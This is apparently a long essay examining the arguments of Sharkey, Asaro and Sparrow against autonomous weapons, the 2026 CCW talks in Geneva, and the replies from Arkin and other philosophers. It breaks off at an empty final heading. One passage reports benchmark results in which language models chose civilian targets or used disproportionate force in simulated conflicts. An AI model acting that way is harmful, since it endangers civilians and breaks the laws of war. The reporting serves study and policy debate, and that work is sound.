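# The case against autonomous killing made by Noel Sharkey, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow

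## The committee and the weapons it opposes

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars formed in 2009, holds that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow set out this position in ICRAC's *Mission Statement*, issued in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. ICRAC is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has similar initials.

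ICRAC's founders were Sharkey, a roboticist who worked at the University of Sheffield; Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund in Germany; Sparrow, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia; and Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York. Sparrow is best known for arguing that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a death caused by an autonomous weapon. Asaro argues that law and human dignity require a person to make the decision to kill, and Sharkey has tried to work out how much control that person must have.

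In 2009 the founders asked governments to urgently discuss arms control for military robots, which they considered a danger to international peace and to civilians in war. They proposed discussing a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems. They also wanted limits on the range and weapons of robots controlled by a person, and on stationing such robots where they would threaten other states. They wanted no nuclear weapons on unmanned systems and no robot weapons in space. They also asked governments to consider whether military robots might lower the threshold of armed conflict, since a government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily.

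### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and starts an attack on them without a specific human decision. Suppose a crew programs a drone with an area to search and a description of the tanks it should hit. If the drone then finds a tank and dives on it without anyone approving that strike, it is an autonomous weapon. The American Predator and Reaper drones are not autonomous weapons, because their crews fly them remotely and decide when to fire. Asaro explicitly excludes them from the weapons he wants to ban.

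Artificial intelligence is not part of the definition. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* notes that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI, and some weapons that use AI cannot attack without permission. Software that marks likely targets on an operator's screen aids a human decision, so long as the operator really makes one.

Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as a Reaper's crew does. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles works this way if an officer stands ready to switch it off. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part once the weapon is active, as with the tank-hunting drone.

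ICRAC's founders used the phrase "man in the loop" in 2009, but the group later grew dissatisfied with such terms. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who spoke for ICRAC at a UN meeting in August 2018, was pleased to see states drop "broad, brush-stroke terms" such as in-the-loop and on-the-loop, according to the group's record of the statement. The problem is that a person who has two seconds and a blurred picture to approve a strike is in the loop but has hardly decided anything. Many critics of autonomous weapons therefore speak of meaningful human control, in which a person has the information, time and means to judge an attack and stop it.

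Two rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, come up throughout the debate. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. A weapon that mistook a farmer carrying a spade for a rifleman and fired would have failed to make this distinction. Proportionality is the duty not to attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who flattened a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof would almost certainly break this rule, even though the sniper is a lawful target. Governments do not dispute that these rules cover autonomous weapons, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, but they disagree about whether the rules are enough.

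### From Sheffield to the United Nations

The new committee got a mixed reception. The robotics blog BotJunkie published a piece titled "Well Intentioned But Kinda Ridiculous", and Sharkey replied to it. In October 2010 the group met other experts at a workshop in Berlin, where a majority voted for a longer and more exact statement. The participants disagreed about its details and about the ethics and political strategy behind it, and some could not sign because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed, including all four founders.

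The Berlin text, which ICRAC publishes alongside the 2009 one, widened the principle. Its signatories held that machines should not decide to injure or incapacitate people either, or to start a battle or a war. They wrote that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any such decision. They also asked for limits on the range, payload and endurance of remotely operated weapons, and on the number that any state could field.

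The signatories also allowed exceptions where automation in weapons "has long been customary" or where there is a compelling case that it protects human life from an immediate threat. A ship's missile defences might well qualify on both counts, so they were not proposing to outlaw every weapon that fires by itself. They rejected in advance the claim that military necessity will require robots to decide for themselves to use violence in order to defeat their opponents. They welcomed the possibility that the principle might make armed robots less effective in combat.

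ICRAC became a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that called for a pre-emptive ban. The discussion ICRAC had asked for took place in May 2014, when eighty-seven countries took part in a four-day meeting of experts in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States use this treaty to restrict or ban weapons that they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. It was the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, and in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) announced that the group had fulfilled the first part of its founding mission.

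Sharkey and Asaro addressed the delegates. Sharkey debated Ron Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on the technical obstacles to making autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law. Sharkey proposed that states focus on how much control a human has over a weapon instead of how autonomous it is. Asaro spoke about the morality of keeping people in charge of the decision to kill.

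Governments sounded fairly receptive. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. A larger number, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, stressed meaningful human control, while the United States spoke instead of "appropriate" human involvement. Sharkey wrote that no country vigorously defended the weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke of their desirability. But agreeing that humans should keep control did not commit any government to a treaty, and several of these governments later disagreed with the campaigners about a treaty.

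ICRAC has kept up its work at the UN. In April 2025 it sent the Secretary-General a submission on military AI, and in May its members spoke on ethics, technology and security at informal consultations of the General Assembly in New York. Asaro said there that ethics had not been the main subject of substantive discussion in the CCW's expert group for many years, according to ICRAC's text of the speech. According to its list of members, Asaro now chairs the committee, Sharkey is emeritus chair, and Altmann, Schwarz and the Lancaster University scholar Lucy Suchman are vice-chairs. Sparrow remains a member.

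### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The CCW now has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations, with a draft due in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites the vote as evidence of broad political support for international controls.

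The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed report of what followed. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told him outside closed meetings. He reports that the majority made gradual concessions through the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate"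 had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The states adopted that weaker version. They will "elaborate" a possible accord, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), summarising Politico's reporting, says the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but granted that others might see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Schwarz was more critical, telling Løvold's newsletter that the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

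The Jerusalem Post counted nearly 100 countries that had wanted binding rules. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres had urged delegates towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Pope Leo XIV also pressed for a treaty. The Red Cross had asked for a binding text within a year. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is an ethical problem that better technology cannot fix. ICRAC's founders took a similar view in 2009. After the conference, the Red Cross (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree a clear mandate for negotiations.

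Russia and the United States led the resistance to binding rules. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom also resisted them. France wanted a "hybrid document", binding in some parts and optional in others, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that need not be a binding protocol. So three of the governments that Sharkey listed in 2014 as supporters of meaningful human control did not support a fully binding treaty in 2026.

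The main reason the resisting states gave is legal. The United States says that international humanitarian law already provides a framework for war, and it would prefer something like guidelines to a new treaty. Le Poidevin reported in September that Russia, India and Turkey support that position. Supporters of the technology also argue that autonomous weapons could react to threats faster than human operators, make fewer errors and spare soldiers from danger. Advocacy groups say the states are resisting because they want fewer limits on developing the weapons. Both explanations can be true, but the legal argument needs an answer whatever the states' motives. If existing law already forbids everything a treaty would forbid, a treaty adds little. ICRAC's founders have to show that handing the decision to a machine is wrong, or ought to be illegal, even when the machine hits only targets that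 the law allows.

### What is known about their use

There is little evidence that anyone has used autonomous weapons in the strict sense. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few places but not widely deployed. Stanciuc reports campaigners' claims that armies have tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. These claims come from people who want a ban, and they are hard to check because a truck destroyed by a drone looks the same whether or not somebody approved the strike.

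Semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though NPR reports that humans remain in control of them for now, if very remotely. The UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones of all kinds. News reports often fail to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Deen writes of a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere, but many of those drones would fall outside Asaro's definition. Military planners clearly expect weapons to become more autonomous. In October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

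## Sparrow on who is responsible when a machine kills

Robert Sparrow was writing about the moral status of robots when he noticed how much robotics research the military paid for, as he recalled in Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). One promotional article about a guided weapon was titled "This bomb can think before it acts", and he wondered whether that could be true. He made his best-known argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), two years before he helped to found ICRAC. He asked who would be to blame if such a weapon committed a war crime, and concluded that nobody would be and that using it would therefore be wrong.

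### The argument of 2007

Sparrow's argument has four steps:

1. A war can be just only if, for the deaths it causes, there is someone whom we can fairly hold responsible.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, we cannot fairly blame its programmers, the officer who sent it or the weapon itself.
3. There is nobody else to blame.
4. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow uses "sufficiently autonomous" to describe a machine that acts for reasons of its own, arising from internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values. It can revise these states and learn from experience, so its makers cannot always predict what it will do, though its actions are not random. A missile that steers itself after launch does not qualify, and he thinks it raises no new ethical questions. Sparrow argues that if an agent acts autonomously in this sense, nobody else is responsible for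 what it does. Andreas Matthias had already named the resulting problem in 2004. He called it a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a death and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

Sparrow insists on a responsible person mainly because he thinks we owe our enemies respect. If nobody will answer for the decision to kill them, we treat them like vermin. Their grieving relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Responsibility also matters for practical reasons, since a rule such as distinction requires someone to obey it and a court cannot try a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that some accidental deaths in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that would make such deaths typical. He has a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines, because the people who lay them do not decide who will die.

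### Who should stand trial?

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned and knows what it is doing. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

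The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have done their work well. They may also have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

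Armed forces would generally prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells may miss, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this would work for a weapon that was merely unpredictable. But people promote autonomous weapons as more reliable at hitting the right targets, and a machine that really chooses its targets differs from an inaccurate gun because the officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it. Punishing the officer therefore becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choice itself.

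The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could lock a robot up, dock any wages it earned, or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if its suffering moved us as a person's does. We would also have to feel that we had wronged the robot and owed it something if we later found out that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. A bereaved relative would hardly be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard, but one that did would be a moral person, so we would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

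### Child soldiers and the fighter pilot

Sparrow argues that a machine could be autonomous enough that its commander is not to blame for what it does, yet still not be responsible itself. He compares it with a child soldier. Children make their own decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children do not understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. They fall between simple tools and full moral agents, in a range with no sharp boundary at either end. Sparrow expects robots to enter this range and finds it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents. An army could still insist on blaming the commander, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they could not control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who must take the blame.

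Sparrow grants that having a person approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, though he predicted that faster combat would remove people from the process. He also argues that a version of the problem can remain even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot who has to interpret a lot of information in seconds. A computer analyses the radar data and shows the pilot moving icons that mark each object as friend or foe and indicate how dangerous it is. Suppose the computer marks an airliner as a bomber and the pilot shoots it down. The pilot made the final decision but relied on the computer's classification.

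Sparrow asks whether we could still hold the pilot responsible but leaves the question open. The answer seems to depend on what sort of thing the AI is. If a faulty radar set misleads a pilot, investigators look for whoever built or maintained it, and they may find that nobody was at fault. They could treat an AI the same way if it is only a complicated instrument. The pilot's case poses a new problem only if the AI belongs in the middle zone with the child soldier.

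### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of this argument. They agree that someone must be responsible, and that neither the programmers nor an unfeeling machine would deserve punishment. But they think a president or general could sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do. A ship's captain already answers for crew misconduct he or she did nothing to cause, because this is part of the job. If nobody will sign, they argue, the army should not deploy the robots.

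Champagne and Tonkens's proposal meets Sparrow's worry about the officer fairly well, since it is less unfair to punish someone who freely accepted the risk, but it does less for the bereaved. The general who signed can explain why the army used the robots, but not why one of them bombed men who had laid down their weapons. Champagne and Tonkens say that their proposal, like scapegoating, blames a person who did not cause the act, but that it does not choose that person arbitrarily. Relatives who wanted to know why someone died might still feel they had been given a scapegoat.

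### Learner drivers, bridges and risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think the comparison with child soldiers works against Sparrow. They grant that children sometimes kill without anyone being fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered James Bulger, a British toddler, and their parents presumably could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is also negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone. Simpson and Müller argue that whoever deploys a nearly autonomous robot is likewise responsible for its unjust killings.

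This is a strong reply. Sparrow's commander armed the machine and sent it somewhere to kill, so the commander is not much like a parent whose grown child has left home. But Kony wanted unjust killings, and the learner was obviously not ready to drive alone. A commander is harder to call negligent if the robot had an excellent record before it bombed the prisoners.

Simpson and Müller deal with careful commanders by borrowing an idea from engineering. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, the people on it may die without anyone being to blame. A robot's tolerance level might likewise allow it to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. If everyone had done their job properly, nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths.

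Simpson and Müller accept that some killings will be blameless, and they ask whether it is fair to impose that risk. They set two conditions. The robots must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers still benefit if it makes them less likely to drown. They note that Arkin and Sharkey disagree on the factual question of whether robots would be safer for civilians. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", but they leave open whether the weapons are acceptable overall, partly because they take seriously the ICRAC founders' worry that the weapons could lower the threshold for war.

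Zac Cogley, a philosopher who later worked on AI ethics in industry, doubts that this answers Sparrow. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, he imagines a battalion that is better trained than any before it and puts civilians at less risk. If one of its soldiers commits a war crime, we still want to know whether that soldier deserves punishment, and we cannot learn that from the battalion's safety record. Simpson and Müller's test suits machines that malfunction, but it does not settle what to do about a machine that understood the situation and chose to kill.

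### Punishing the robot

Cogley's own solution is to blame the machine. He imagines future robots that feel no pain but have what he calls "machine guilt", a state in which the robot registers that it has done wrong and revises its judgements about what to do. When people blame someone, they mark an act as wrong and try to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge its wrongdoing and change. Punishment could also teach the robot, much as it is supposed to teach people. Cogley thinks that if we still felt unsatisfied because the robot was not in pain, we should question our desire to inflict pain.

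He also cites an experiment in which people played a game judged by a robot called Robovie. They had to find seven objects, and the game was set up so that everyone found more, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so this is evidence that people will blame robots, not that robots deserve blame.

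Cogley admits that his proposal may not strictly be punishment, because it need not harm the robot. It looks more like repair. Champagne and Tonkens had objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that adjusting a robot's programming might prevent another atrocity but would leave the original one unpunished. The families of the dead soldiers would have the same complaint about Cogley's proposal.

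### Are the machine's choices really ours?

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, the philosopher Michael Robillard rejects the middle zone altogether, arguing that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not. If it is, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, and we might wrong it by making it fight our wars. If it is not an agent, its choices are really those of the people who designed, programmed and deployed it. He sees no moral difference between running a decision procedure as software and having an office full of workers carry it out. The people behind the weapon are responsible for harm they should have foreseen and could have prevented. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like any other equipment failure. Robillard worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages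 designers and commanders to stop examining their own conduct.

Robillard's either-or argument overlooks cases like the child soldier, who is an agent but not a fully responsible one. It is more convincing about the machines that armies have now. Even with these, as a reader commenting on his post pointed out, it may be hard to tell which of the many people involved was at fault. That is a serious practical problem, but it differs from Sparrow's claim that even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame.

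Sparrow's responsibility gap requires a stronger kind of autonomy than present weapons have. He wrote in 2007 that existing weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Champagne and Tonkens thought his argument did not apply to any military robot that existed when they wrote, and Cogley limits his own case to future robots. The ability to select and attack a target without human approval is not enough to create the gap, because a weapon can do this without having goals of its own. Unpredictability is not enough either, since an artillery shell can also land where nobody expected.

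In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) describes a recent strike in Ukraine that illustrates the difference. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia while completely beyond their operators' control. Their software guided them towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path, exploded near three people running for shelter and killed them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. But the drone did not decide to kill them for reasons of its own. Its makers trained it to look for fuel canisters, and soldiers sent it to a place where civilians were likely to be. Moffett thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime, and there are people who could be held responsible for it.

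Two months later Jacobin published an interview with Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). In its introduction, the magazine warns of AI that directs weapons "with minimal human oversight". Such weapons may well exist already, but a lack of oversight does not by itself create the responsibility gap that Sparrow described in 2007.

### From responsibility to respect

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow himself questioned how far the argument reached, writing that it probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy than he was now assuming. Some of the weapons that militaries were planning seemed likely to have no agency and would simply carry out the intentions of whoever launched them. He therefore looked for an objection that would hold even if the commander was clearly responsible.

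He also conceded a good deal to Arkin, who argues that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Sparrow wrote that the common objection that autonomous weapons can never tell military targets from civilian ones "simply looks false" in some restricted settings. There are few civilian submarines, and tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Within a limited area, robots might identify submarines, aircraft or tanks very reliably, perhaps more reliably than people.

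Sparrow did not extend this to fighting insurgents or infantry in cities, where a machine would have to understand what people were doing and why. Even in the restricted settings, a machine might fail to recognise an enemy who could no longer fight. A badly wounded soldier can look like one lying in ambush, and a sinking warship may have much the same radar profile as a working one. Sparrow also rejected Arkin's view that robots need only do better than human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot use the fact that other soldiers kill three as an excuse. But this objection will not persuade anyone who thinks the number of civilian deaths matters most.

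His new argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. There should still be a relationship between the attacker and the target as human beings. If a robot does the killing, there is no such relationship, because in a sense nobody decides that the target should die. But this argument also requires the robot to be some kind of agent. If it is only a tool, the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. That officer may not know who will die, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away.

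So Sparrow considered what sending a robot to kill someone expresses toward that person. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the person's humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention. Sparrow cited a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and he took it to mean that most people find such killing deeply disrespectful. On this view, an autonomous weapon is wrong in itself, even if it hits only lawful targets. Many people think the same of poison gas. Asaro made a related argument about human dignity in law.

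Sparrow's reading of the survey is questionable, since people may dislike the idea of killer robots because they expect them to malfunction, and might accept more reliable ones. His argument's reliance on convention is a bigger weakness. Simpson and Müller had already predicted that people would get used to robots, as they got used to supermarket self-checkout machines, and would stop finding it disrespectful to be killed by one. Attitudes to artillery changed in a similar way. Sparrow admits in a note that if people do get used to killer robots, his argument "will eventually lapse", though he thinks public outrage is more likely to grow. He told Ethics & International Affairs that either could happen, and that anyone who wants to prevent these weapons from becoming normal should try to strengthen the convention against them now.

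## Asaro on why law and dignity require a human decision

Sparrow's argument from respect would no longer hold if people got used to killer robots. Peter Asaro had already proposed a basis for the objection that depends less on public attitudes. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that the laws of war already assume that a person decides when to kill, and that governments should turn this assumption into an explicit ban. He thinks nobody can apply the principles of distinction and proportionality without judgement, and he argues that this judgement is part of what makes a killing lawful. He also argues that a commander can pass on the authority to kill only to another responsible human being. He concludes that people and states have a duty not to let machines initiate lethal force.

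### The man in the farmhouse

Asaro says it is tempting to treat distinction as a sorting rule, as if everyone in a war zone were either a combatant or a civilian and a complicated enough rule could tell which. But civilians lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in the fighting, and the Red Cross has published guidelines for deciding when they do. An act must meet three tests:

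- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation.** The act would cause that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that would.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to help one side in the conflict at the expense of another.

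Suppose a man in ordinary clothes fires a rifle from a farmhouse at approaching soldiers. He meets the first test because his shots could kill them, and the second because the shots would cause that harm directly. If he is fighting for the other side, he also meets the third, and the soldiers may lawfully shoot him. But if these soldiers have been murdering villagers and he is defending his family, there is no belligerent nexus and he is still a protected civilian. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. The shopkeeper who sold him the cartridges probably fails the second test, because the sale hurt nobody until the man chose to shoot.

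Applying the tests therefore requires understanding motives, causes and tactics. Asaro points out that the Red Cross calls the tests guidelines, not rules, because they guide a moral agent through several layers of interpretation. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because a commander has to weigh lives against a military objective when neither has a fixed value, and the law has no formula for doing it.

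### From judgement to a duty

Asaro would object even if the programming problems could be solved, and he explains why with a comparison to the courts. He describes due process as the right to question the rules and whether they fit the case, and to appeal to human understanding. A program that reached the right verdict more often than judges do would still take that right away. He concludes that no machine, however well it performed, would be an acceptable replacement for the person who decides. Likewise, a killing in war is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and he thinks only human control and responsibility can guarantee that.

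The comparison is loose, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing before a shell lands. A weaker requirement still applies in war, that somebody on the attacking side should think about whether the killing is justified.

Asaro then argues from the chain of command, in which authority passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private. At each level a responsible person takes on the authority, and their superior must supervise them. An autonomous weapon is not a responsible person, so nobody can pass the authority to it. This argument differs from Sparrow's responsibility gap, because the commander may be entirely to blame for delegating the decision.

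The resulting duty is not to let a machine start lethal force "independently of human determinations of its moral and legal legitimacy". It applies to every use of force, whether by police, border guards, prisons or armies. A person who merely presses a button under time pressure does not satisfy it. Asaro notes that a treaty based on this duty would be new in arms control, because it would regulate how people decide to use a weapon instead of banning a particular weapon or its effects.

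The legal step in Asaro's argument is open to challenge. The people who wrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949 assumed that combatants would be human because there were no others, but that does not mean they required it. Similarly, traffic laws written for human drivers do not settle whether a car may drive itself. Asaro calls the requirement "implicit" and wants a treaty to state it, which suggests that existing law does not clearly contain it.

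Human Rights Watch has suggested another legal argument. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Wareham (2025) relied on the Martens Clause, an old provision of humanitarian law that protects civilians and combatants through "the principles of humanity and dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. The clause gives ethical objections some legal standing. But public conscience can change, so the argument has the same weakness as Sparrow's argument from respect.

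### Could a machine decide well?

Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He thinks that if opponents answer only the empirical question, a clever programmer could eventually prove them wrong.

Noel Sharkey made a technical case in *Killing Made Easy*, a 2012 chapter. He wrote that a computer could obey the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" only if it had a precise definition of a civilian, but the law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Sensors were also too crude. They might show that something was a person or an animal but not much else, and British teenagers could beat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Above all, robots could not understand what people were doing and why, whereas a soldier can recognise insurgents burying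 their dead or children forced to carry empty rifles. Sharkey granted that the problem would be smaller against an enemy in clearly marked uniforms.

Noel Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one, as his fellow Sheffield computer scientist Amanda Sharkey explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). The easy problem is choosing the bomb that would kill the fewest children near a school, which software might well be able to do. The hard problem is deciding whether the target justifies any attack near the school, and Noel Sharkey thinks that takes an accountable commander with experience and a grasp of the situation.

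### How the forecasts have aged

The argument about definitions has weakened the most over time. Programmers no longer have to define a target, because they can train a model to recognize one from examples. But a model trained to recognize gunmen still cannot determine from the appearance of the man in the farmhouse why he is shooting.

Asaro wrote in 2012 that autonomous systems would be able to learn very little, and that no known system could draw insight from contradictory legal views. The second claim looks out of date, because language models can now set out both sides of a legal dispute, but they do not yet apply the law reliably. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and found that every model fell short of the laws of war. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate targeting of civilians 19%.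 The advanced models avoided the worst errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when several objectives competed. Small models designed for portable hardware, which are easier to fit on a weapon, committed basic violations.

Other tests had similar results. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every language model tested chose some civilian targets. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small models were shown pictures of drones, and each confused civilian and hostile ones at least once. These results fit Noel Sharkey's view that proportionality is the hard part, but newer models may do better, and soldiers also make mistakes.

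Asaro also wrote in 2012 that autonomous weapons did not exist. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that its drones had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial with no human direction. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that ten drones took part near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The operators had no video and no link to the drones. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The account comes mainly from Kokhanovskyy, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed in August.

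If he is right, the trial matches Noel Sharkey's forecast that for 25 years robot weapons would at best resemble the BLU-108, an American munition that releases four warheads to look for hot objects such as vehicles. It can find a target but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Kokhanovskyy's drones apparently did not make that distinction either, so any protection for civilians came from the choice of where to send the drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators of the drone used in the Zaporizhzhia strike in July 2026 "selected a target category, not a victim".

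Asaro's own technical argument now focuses more on reliability than on definitions. In Asaro (2025), *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, he told the UN meeting that good data from war zones is scarce and soon out of date, and that each major update to a system can break something that used to work. Nobody yet has adequate methods for checking such systems.

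### Arkin's ethical governor

Ron Arkin proposes to make robots obey the law better than soldiers do by translating the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints on what a robot may do. Before the robot fires, software he calls an "ethical governor" checks the action against these constraints and blocks it if it violates them. The Economist illustrated the idea with a drone hunting a car full of terrorists. If the car is overtaking a school bus, the drone waits until the bus is clear.

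The governor could save lives without being perfect, because the alternative is a frightened or angry human being. Arkin cites an official American survey that found disturbing conduct and attitudes among soldiers and marines in Iraq. A robot does not act out of revenge, and its owners can accept losing it. It can wait to see whether a car approaching a checkpoint carries a bomb, while a soldier who waits may die. The law requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a machine might follow that rule more strictly than someone who fears for his life. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross, accepted in 2011 that a robot could in principle be more ethical and cautious than a human, though he doubted that anyone could program one reliably. If Arkin is right, insisting on a human decision will sometimes get civilians killed.

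Noel Sharkey replies that the governor can protect a school bus only if the robot can recognize that the bus is full of children and not guards. He adds that a robot without anger also has no sympathy or mercy, and he would rather spend the money on training soldiers. He sees value in the constraints as safety features, as long as they are not described as a conscience.

Asaro's reply is more accommodating. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which should remove much of their fear. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any person, he thinks an army should use it to advise the person who decides. That would keep most of the benefit Arkin promises without giving the machine authority to kill.

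It would not keep all of it, because an angry operator could ignore good advice. Asaro could deal with this by letting the governor block a human's shot, since the duty he defends forbids machines to start lethal force but not to prevent it. Jamming is a harder problem. If it cuts the link to the operator, the army may have to choose between an autonomous drone, a less accurate weapon such as artillery, and no attack at all. Asaro's principle would lead to more civilian deaths if the army then fired artillery that killed more civilians than the drone would have.

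### Are these weapons inevitable?

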